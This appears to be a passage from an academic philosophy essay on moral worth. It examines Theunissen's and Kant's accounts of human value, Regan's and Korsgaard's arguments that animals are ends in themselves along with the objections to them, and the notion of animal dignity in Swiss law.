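The philosopher David Sussman asked Theunissen why a person's being good for herself should matter to anyone else. She answers with Thomas Nagel's idea that some goods give everyone reasons. I have reason to want you to have food and shelter, whoever you are. Nagel thought that someone's goal of climbing Kilimanjaro gave reasons only to the climber. Theunissen disagrees, because the climb takes skill, trust and knowledge of the mountain, which anyone can recognise as part of a good human life. But, as Ridge pointed out about Korsgaard's climber, I can see why the climb is good for the climber without having any reason to help. Theunissen relies on Nagel's view to explain why I would have a reason, but she does not defend that view.

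If Nagel is right, the worth she describes is unconditional in the sense that it does not depend on whether anyone wants or needs the person, or even on whether the person values herself. This gives a better answer about Maria von Herbert than Korsgaard's later view does, since Herbert was still able to value things when she valued almost nothing. The worth is relational, but the relation is to oneself, so a person alone in the universe would have it.

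On Theunissen's account, a person's value depends on having the capacity to live well. Kraut quotes her statement that the account does not cover people in an irreversible coma or "people with profound disabilities". For Kant, dignity depends on a different capacity, the capacity for a good will. A prisoner who will spend the rest of his life in a dark cell can still have a good will, for example by refusing to betray his friends, though he may have no chance of living well. Theunissen can say that bad luck affects how his life goes without changing his worth, but Kraut wonders how much value there can be in a capacity that someone never gets to use. If most human lives go badly, Theunissen's explanation of why people matter becomes less convincing in the cases where they most need protection.

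Kraut gives another counterexample, a soldier who dies in a failed rescue. His courage benefits nobody, yet we rightly admire it. Theunissen can answer that human beings need courage in general, because many good things depend on it. This explains why courage is a virtue, but not why we admire this act as much as a successful one. Kant's view that a good will shines like a jewel even when it achieves nothing fits this case better.

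### A man whom nobody needs

Suppose a man of seventy has outlived his family, has no friends and is too ill to work. He lives alone in a rented room, and nobody would notice his death for weeks. His landlord wants the room and plans to forge his signature on a notice to leave. On Hobbes's account, the man is worth nothing.

A believer in absolute worth will say that the tenant already has it and the landlord ignores it. Sensen would say that the landlord's own reason commands him to respect every human being, including the tenant, and that he need not first find anything precious in him. On Bader's view, the landlord must act only on maxims that could be laws for the tenant as well as for himself, and forgery works only if the tenant does not do the same to him. The tenant's loneliness makes no difference to any of these answers.

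Theunissen has to look more closely at the life of a man who is good for no one else. He may follow the football or feed the sparrows on his windowsill, and in doing so he is good for himself. If he has lost interest in everything, she can still appeal to his capacity to care about something again.

If a stroke then permanently destroys the man's ability to reason, all these answers become less secure. Kant's absolute worth, Sensen's command and Bader's status all concern beings capable of morality, and Theunissen's account may no longer cover him either. But he can still be cold, hungry or frightened. Since 2023 Theunissen has held that what is good or bad for someone matters whether or not that person has worth, so she can say that the landlord has a reason to keep the heating on for the man's own sake.

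## Animals as ends in themselves, from Regan to Korsgaard

A dog can be as cold, hungry or frightened as a person, but it cannot reason, so Kant concluded that nobody owes it anything. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), the American philosopher Tom Regan kept Kant's idea of an end in itself but dropped the requirement that such a being must have reason. Korsgaard later argued that Kant's own premises lead to a similar conclusion, although Kant himself did not draw it.

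### Inherent value and the subject of a life

Regan opposed utilitarianism as well as Kant. In an essay also called *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (1985) says that utilitarians think of an individual as a cup of sweet or bitter liquid. The sweeter the liquid, the better, but the cup itself is worth nothing. Utilitarians value the satisfactions in a life and not the individual who has them. Regan then imagines killing his rich, bad-tempered Aunt Bea, who wants to go on living, and giving much of her money to a children's hospital. A utilitarian has to approve of the killing if nobody finds out and the children gain more than she loses.

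Regan thinks this theory leaves out inherent value, which belongs to individuals and not to their experiences. In his preface to a new edition of *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) compares inherent value to Kant's idea of ends in themselves and says it does not depend on how happy, talented, deserving or useful someone is. In his view, nobody may treat an individual who has this value as a resource for others, however great the benefit.

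Regan holds that an individual has inherent value if it is the subject of a life. Edwards quotes his full list of features in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*. Subjects of a life have beliefs, desires, memories, emotions and a sense of their own future. They feel pleasure and pain, act to get what they want, and remain the same individuals over time. Their lives go well or badly for them, whether or not they are of use to anyone. Regan was sure that mentally normal mammals of a year or more meet this description. He set this limit cautiously, and later argued that birds meet the description too and that fish may.

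His argument for including animals has six steps.

1. It is wrong to use any human being as a mere resource, however unintelligent, useless or unpopular that person is.
2. The best explanation is that all these people have inherent value, and have it equally.
3. Small children and people with severe cognitive disabilities have this value, although they cannot act on moral principles.
4. So the value cannot depend on the capacity for morality, but being the subject of a life is enough for it.
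5. Many animals are subjects of a life.
6. These animals therefore have inherent value, equal to that of human beings, and the same right to respectful treatment.

Regan defends equal inherent value by arguing that if talent or intelligence could raise someone's value, gifted people might be entitled to use everyone else, and slavery could become acceptable. But this shows only that we would dislike the alternative. Jan Narveson complained that Regan relies too heavily on intuitions. Regan replies that by intuitions he means beliefs that survive cool and impartial reflection, and that he also tests theories for consistency, precision, scope and simplicity. This method is respectable, but it does not clearly favour his conclusion. Many thoughtful people are as sure that a human being matters more than a rabbit as they are that slavery is wrong. Regan has to explain away the first belief while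 relying on the second.

R. G. Frey, a utilitarian, argued that human lives are not all equally valuable, because some go so badly that we would not wish them on our worst enemies. Regan replied that Frey confuses how well a life goes with the value of the individual who lives it. Maria von Herbert's case shows that Regan is right.

Edwards makes a better objection. Everything on Regan's list comes in degrees, since a dog remembers less than a person and looks less far ahead. If these features give individuals their value, those who have more of them would seem to be worth more. Rawls faced the same problem with people, and compared them to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside it. Regan could answer that having a life of one's own doesn't come in degrees, and that a dog's life is as much its own as a person's is. This is plausible, but it makes most of the list unnecessary,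 because a creature that could only feel would also have a life of its own.

It would also help Regan with the two human beings whom Kantians struggled to include. A newborn is under a year old, and the woman of thirty who enjoys warm baths may have no sense of her future. Regan does not exclude them, because he never says that being the subject of a life is necessary for inherent value. But if they do not meet his criterion, he needs some other reason to say they have inherent value.

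### The dog in the lifeboat

Regan's answer to one imaginary case seems to contradict his claim that animals and people have equal value. Four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can carry only four, and they will all drown unless one of them goes overboard. Regan says it should be the dog. He would even throw a million dogs overboard to save one person.

Regan reasons that death harms an individual by taking away opportunities for satisfaction, and that each of the four people has more to lose than the dog. According to his worse-off principle, when we have to harm some innocent individuals to spare others, we should spare whoever stands to lose most, even if many others each suffer a smaller harm. On this view, the deaths of a million dogs are not worse than the death of one person, because no single dog loses as much as the person would. Regan considers how many individuals are harmed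 only when the harms are comparable, and then he would harm the few to spare the many.

Edwards replies that death also destroys inherent value. If the dog has as much inherent value as a person, it loses as much of that value by dying, and the fair way to choose between equals is to draw straws. Regan rejects a lottery because he thinks no reasonable person would give the dog an equal chance. Edwards agrees, but concludes that Regan should give up the claim that the two have equal inherent value.

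Regan has a good answer to part of this. Suppose one patient is about to lose a leg and another a finger. A surgeon who treats the leg first does not think that patient is worth more. Similarly, we can save the person who has the most to lose without ranking anyone's worth, as long as worth is about how individuals should be treated and is not another possession they lose when they die.

The answer works less well when everyone in the boat is human. If the fifth passenger is the woman of thirty instead of a dog, she probably has fewer opportunities for satisfaction than the others, so Regan's principle seems to require throwing her overboard. Most people would insist on drawing straws. The German constitutional court refused to make this kind of comparison when it held that airline passengers with minutes to live had the same right to life as everyone else. If equal worth entitles the woman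 to draw a straw, Regan has to explain why it does not entitle the dog to one.

Judith Barad-Andrade, whom Edwards quotes, reversed the case. In her version the four people are friendless and cynical and spend their free time watching television, while the dog has puppies at home and has just rescued a child from a burning building. If opportunities for satisfaction decide the matter, it is no longer obvious that the dog should be sacrificed.

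Peter Singer accused Regan of inconsistency for another reason. He asked why we may drown a dog to save the people in a lifeboat, but may not experiment on a sick dog to save people with the same disease. Regan answers that nobody violated anyone's rights to put them in the lifeboat, whereas a scientist violates an animal's rights by bringing it into a laboratory to use it. This is true of animals that laboratories breed or buy, but Singer's dog is already ill, and no one violated its rights by letting it catch a disease. Regan would do better to say that the people in the boat do not need the dog, and would be just as safe if it had stayed on shore. The scientist does need the dog, as the surgeon needs the healthy man's organs. Since Regan mainly objects to treating animals as resources, he can forbid the experiment and still allow the drowning.

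### Korsgaard's argument from our own good

Regan believes in inherent value because he thinks the best moral theory needs it, so anyone who prefers a different theory can reject inherent value. Korsgaard wants to show that we all already commit ourselves to the value of animals whenever we choose something for our own good. She first gave the argument in detail in her 2004 lectures, developed it in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), and summarised the book in *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022). The argument has seven steps.

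1. To choose something rationally, I have to think it good absolutely, meaning that it is worth pursuing and that others have reason to respect my pursuit of it.
2. I have no knowledge of values that exist apart from anyone's point of view. All I have to go on is that some things are good for me and others are bad for me.
3. So when I pursue what is good for me, I treat it as good absolutely for no further reason than that it is good for me.
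4. I thereby claim to be an end in itself, in the sense of a being whose good matters absolutely.
5. I claim this as a being for whom things can be good or bad. Much of what is good for me, such as food, warmth and freedom from pain, is good for me as an animal.
6. Other animals are also beings for whom things can be good or bad.
7. So I must treat them as ends in themselves in this sense too.

Suppose the man from the choir comes home soaked and lights a fire. He does it because the cold is bad for him, and he thinks this is reason enough. His dog is just as wet and is shivering beside him. If the man's discomfort is worth relieving simply because it is bad for someone, then the dog's is too.

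Korsgaard's argument depends on what it means for something to be good or bad *for* a creature. She starts with things that can work well or badly, such as a car. Rust is bad for a car, but only because people want to drive it. Drought is bad for a plant in a fuller sense, because a plant keeps itself alive. An animal also feels thirst and looks for water, so water is good from the animal's own point of view. She says that an animal matters to itself. Humans have other goods, such as science and philosophy, but she thinks that even in valuing these we value the good of a creature that pursues its own good.

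### Two ways of being an end in itself

Kant would object to the fourth step, since he thought that only a being who can make moral laws is an end in itself. Korsgaard answers that he treated two senses of the phrase as one.

A being can be an end in itself in two senses, which Korsgaard calls the active and passive aspects of our idea of ourselves. In the active sense, a being is an end as a lawmaker. When the man decides to light his fire, he makes a claim on other people, because he expects them not to put it out. Only rational beings are ends in this sense. In the passive sense, a being is an end because it has a good of its own. The man had already treated himself as this kind of end when he decided that his being cold was worth doing something about, and the dog is one too.

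Korsgaard agrees with Kant that only rational beings make the moral law but denies that it protects only those who make it. If only men could vote, and they passed a law guaranteeing everyone free speech, a woman could appeal to that law against a man who tried to silence her. Kant's own "passive" citizens likewise cannot vote but have the law's protection. In her view, autonomy lets us demand that nobody torture us, but we make that demand partly because torture hurts.

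Colin McLear, who reviewed Korsgaard's 2018 book, doubts that this removes what people found objectionable in Kant. On her theory, the suffering of a hen on a factory farm gives nobody a reason to act unless rational beings endorse the good of creatures like the hen, so the wrong still depends on something about us. This is correct, but on her theory the same is true of human suffering, so she is not treating the hen as Kant treated the old dog. McLear's point is an objection to her view that all value comes from valuing. Langton had made a similar objection when she asked whether Maria von Herbert still mattered after she stopped valuing herself.

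### Why Korsgaard denies that human beings are superior

Regan believed that human lives can be richer than those of other animals, though he denied that this entitles us to exploit them. Korsgaard thinks it makes almost no sense to rank people above animals, because whatever matters has to matter to someone, as acorns matter to squirrels and coffee to people. If someone asks whether people or squirrels matter more, she asks to whom. She therefore calls value "tethered", and she defended this view of goodness again in *The Natural History of the Good* (2025). Mark Bernstein explains in a review of Korsgaard's book that human superiority would make sense if the human good were part of every creature's good, but a mountain goat is no better off when people get what they want.

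Many people would argue that humans are superior to other animals because only humans can act morally. Korsgaard replies that having a moral nature means being able to act well or badly. Moral standards do not apply to pigs, so pigs do not fall short of them. We can still value our moral nature by trying to live up to it, as a man can care about being a good father without thinking less of men who have no children.

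Korsgaard makes a similar point about pleasure. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and she asks for whom it would be better. A pig cannot enjoy poetry, so its life is no worse without poetry. She cites the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who reports that pigs love nothing more than rooting around in straw, which would give Socrates little pleasure.

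In a review of Korsgaard's book for the journal *Philosophy*, Saunders asks us to compare our world with one whose only living thing is a blobfish. Saunders thinks our world is better, because it has more individuals and more kinds of creature. Korsgaard has to say that our world is better for us and the other is better for the blobfish. Anyone who already agrees that whatever is good must be good for someone can probably accept this.

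Korsgaard's refusal to rank creatures is harder to accept when we have to choose between them. If a firefighter can save only a child or a dog from a fire, nearly everyone thinks she should save the child. Regan can say that the child has more to lose, but Korsgaard cannot say that the child is more important. She could say that human beings have special duties to one another as fellow lawmakers, but this would not explain why the same choice seems right to someone who thinks a child matters more than a dog regardless of those duties. In her 2004 lectures, Korsgaard left open the possibility that it is worse to mistreat animals with a fuller sense of themselves, and worst to mistreat human beings. That would support saving the child, but it is hard to reconcile with her later refusal to rank creatures.

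### Whether we value our animal nature only as rational beings

The man by the fire might say that he values his comfort only because it is the comfort of a rational being. He would then have to respect other people's comfort, but not his dog's. Kahn argues that Korsgaard cannot rule this out, and that her argument therefore fails at the fifth step.

Korsgaard replies by asking the objector to imagine that he will soon lose his reason, but can decide now whether somebody will torture him afterwards. If he says the torture would not matter, she thinks he is lying or deceiving himself. She also replies that the argument does not require us to value our animal nature in this restricted way, since many things are good for us simply as animals.

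Kahn is not convinced that such a person must be insincere. He gives his students a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which someone will wipe your brain clean and then torture you. Only a handful say they should be afraid. But a student who thinks she will no longer exist has no reason to fear for herself, and can still think it would be terrible to torture whoever is left. The question therefore tests the students' beliefs about survival as much as their beliefs about pain.

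But Korsgaard's test has its own flaw. She counts a man with dementia as a rational being, so the objector can say that he cares about the torture because the victim is still a rational being. To find out whether he values animal nature in itself, she would have to ask him about a creature that never had a rational nature, and that is the question in dispute.

Kahn also points out that people care what happens to their corpses without thinking that every corpse is an end in itself. So we can care about our own animal bodies without valuing animal bodies in general. His last objection is that Korsgaard's 1986 regress argument made rational choice the condition of all other value. If so, our animal interests have value only because they belong to beings who can choose rationally. This is a strong objection to extending that argument to animals. It is weaker against her later view that to value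 someone is to care about what is good for them, because we can value a dog that way.

### The missing premise

Andrew Chignell, in a review of Korsgaard's book for *Mind*, accepts that some things are good for animals and looks for a relevant difference between them and us. Korsgaard gives the example of deciding that her wish to grow vegetables is a reason to have a garden. She says her only reason is that the garden is good for her. Chignell suggests two explanations. She may treat the garden as good absolutely because it is *her* good, or more generally a human one. Or her standing may come from her ability to treat her own good as good absolutely, which other animals do not have. Neither explanation requires her to treat a dog's good as good absolutely.

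Korsgaard had partly answered the first suggestion in 2004. If I treat my good as important merely because it is mine, I have no more reason to care about other people than about dogs. An egoist may accept this, but it does not help someone who wants to include all human beings and exclude animals. If I instead treat my good as important because it is human, I need to explain why being human matters. The usual answer is that human beings can reason, which leads to Chignell's second suggestion.

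The second suggestion is harder to answer. It is close to Kant's own position, and it suits a theory on which rational beings give things value by choosing them. But it has difficulty explaining what we owe to those who cannot choose. If a nurse finds that the orphaned newborn's blanket has slipped off, the nurse has a reason to cover her, even though the newborn cannot think of her own good as good absolutely. The reason is surely that the baby is cold. The man, too, had a reason to light the fire because he was cold, not because he could reflect on being cold.

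Korsgaard therefore needs the further premise that having a good is enough to make a being an end in itself, whether or not it can endorse that good. The nurse's case makes this premise very believable. But Korsgaard wanted an argument that anyone who makes choices would have to accept, and someone can reject this premise and keep making choices without contradiction. Erkan's 2025 reconstruction of her theory makes the extension to animals even harder, because Erkan bases objective value on mutual recognition, which dogs cannot take part in.

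McLear suggests that Kantians could instead include animals by questioning whether animals lack reason. Researchers have given dolphins, monkeys and rats difficult patterns to tell apart. A wrong answer brings a penalty, but the animal can choose to skip to a new trial. Animals skip mostly when their accuracy falls to the level of chance, as people do when they report feeling unsure. McLear infers that some animals can control their own thinking without being able to think about themselves as thinkers. If this control is what makes a being rational, many more animals are rational than Kant supposed. But an animal that knows when to skip a trial may still be unable to act on a moral principle. If Kant based dignity on the capacity for morality, these experiments do not show that any animal has dignity in his sense.

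### The universal-law test

Korsgaard relies on the Formula of Humanity because Kant's universal-law test gives animals almost no protection. On her reading, a maxim fails the test if its method would stop working once everybody used it, as false promises would. But people can eat pigs and shoot deer no matter how many others do the same. Hunting a species to extinction might fail the test, but only because it would leave nothing for other hunters.

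Korsgaard imagines a vivisectionist who offers his former pet cat a treat to lure it to the laboratory table. The trick depends on trust, as a false promise does, but it would still work if every vivisectionist used it, since the cats would never find out. She concludes that Kant's universal law test is inadequate, and notes that it also fails to rule out killing or injuring people. So the test's failure to rule out mistreating animals is not evidence that we may do what we like to them.

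Saunders thinks Korsgaard has discovered a deep conflict between Kant's theory and our duties to animals, and then avoids it by adding that the universal-law formula need not be flawed as a criterion of right and wrong. The complaint is fair, because Kant believed that his formulas express the same law. On Bader's reading, for example, the universal-law formula requires only that others who are capable of morality could act on our maxims, and a horse cannot act on any maxim. If the Formula of Humanity protects horses, it requires something that the universal-law formula does not, and Korsgaard has departed from Kant further than she admits.

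### Killing, eating and experimenting on animals

Regan wanted to end the use of animals in science, commercial animal farming, and commercial and sport hunting and trapping. He did not think better conditions would be enough. A calf with straw, more space and a few companions suffers less than one in a crate, but the farmer still views it as a resource. In Regan's view, treating animals as resources is the fundamental wrong, and the suffering makes it worse.

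Korsgaard also thinks that we should not eat animals, however kindly farmers raise them. In her view, life itself is normally good for an animal, so even a painless death deprives it of something good. Defenders of humane farming may reply that the animal would never have lived if nobody had wanted to eat it. But parents do not gain a right to kill a child by giving her life, and it is unclear why a farmer should gain such a right over a calf.

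Korsgaard also rejects scientific experiments on animals. In 2004 she warned against defending them with the phrase "saving many human lives", because everyone dies eventually and much research only makes lives longer. The warning is useful for some research, but the phrase describes well enough what a vaccine does for a child who would otherwise have died at five. To condemn the experiments behind that vaccine, Korsgaard has to say that we may not use animals even to save children. She accepts this, because we may not use other people to save children either.

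Regan was confident that his theory covered mammals and birds, while Korsgaard's includes every animal that can have pleasant or painful experiences. Regan also compares what a dog and a person would lose by dying. Korsgaard denies that we can add up what is good for different creatures, because no one exists for whom the total would be good. This supports her objection to sacrificing one animal for many people, but leaves her without an easy reason to save five dogs from a fire instead of one.

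Korsgaard is more open than many defenders of animal rights to keeping pets and working animals. She thinks people may keep both if this is compatible with the animals' good and institutions protect them from being wholly at their owners' mercy. She disagrees with abolitionists who want no domestic animals at all.

Korsgaard's view also raises the question of whether we should protect antelopes from lions, if an antelope is an end in itself. Some philosophers have proposed that we should eventually replace predators with plant-eating animals if we can. Korsgaard replies that we would then have to control how their former prey breed, which would in effect make all wild animals domestic. She also argues that replacing lions with gentler creatures would not make life better for lions, just as moving richer people into a poor neighbourhood does not help the families who have to leave. She concedes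 that we cannot treat every animal as our moral standards require, since animals live by eating one another, but she does not accept this as an excuse for what people do to them.

### Dignity in Swiss law

Swiss law recognizes the dignity of animals, but not as dignity in Kant's sense. Article 120 of the constitution, which goes back to a 1992 referendum, requires the federal government to take account of the "dignity of living beings" when it regulates the use of genetic material from animals, plants and other organisms. A separate article protects human dignity.

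The Swiss Animal Welfare Act of 2005 defines an animal's dignity as its inherent worth, which people must respect when they deal with it. But putting an animal under strain does not violate its dignity if overriding interests justify the strain. Strain includes pain, fear, humiliation, major changes to the animal's appearance or abilities, and excessive use of it as an instrument. A scientist who plans a painful experiment therefore has to show that the expected benefit outweighs the animal's suffering. In 2009 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court upheld a refusal to allow two experiments on macaques in Zurich, because the benefit was too uncertain.

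In Kant's terms, the Act gives animals something closer to a price, since a large enough benefit can justify what people do to them. German judges do not let benefits outweigh human dignity, and Regan would not let them outweigh inherent value. Unlike Kant, the Act protects animals for their own sake, and it can forbid humiliating treatment that causes no pain and makes nobody crueller to other people. But it does not protect an animal's life as such. A Swiss farmer may kill a healthy calf for its meat if he follows the rules on pain and distress, which is roughly what Kant permitted in 1797.
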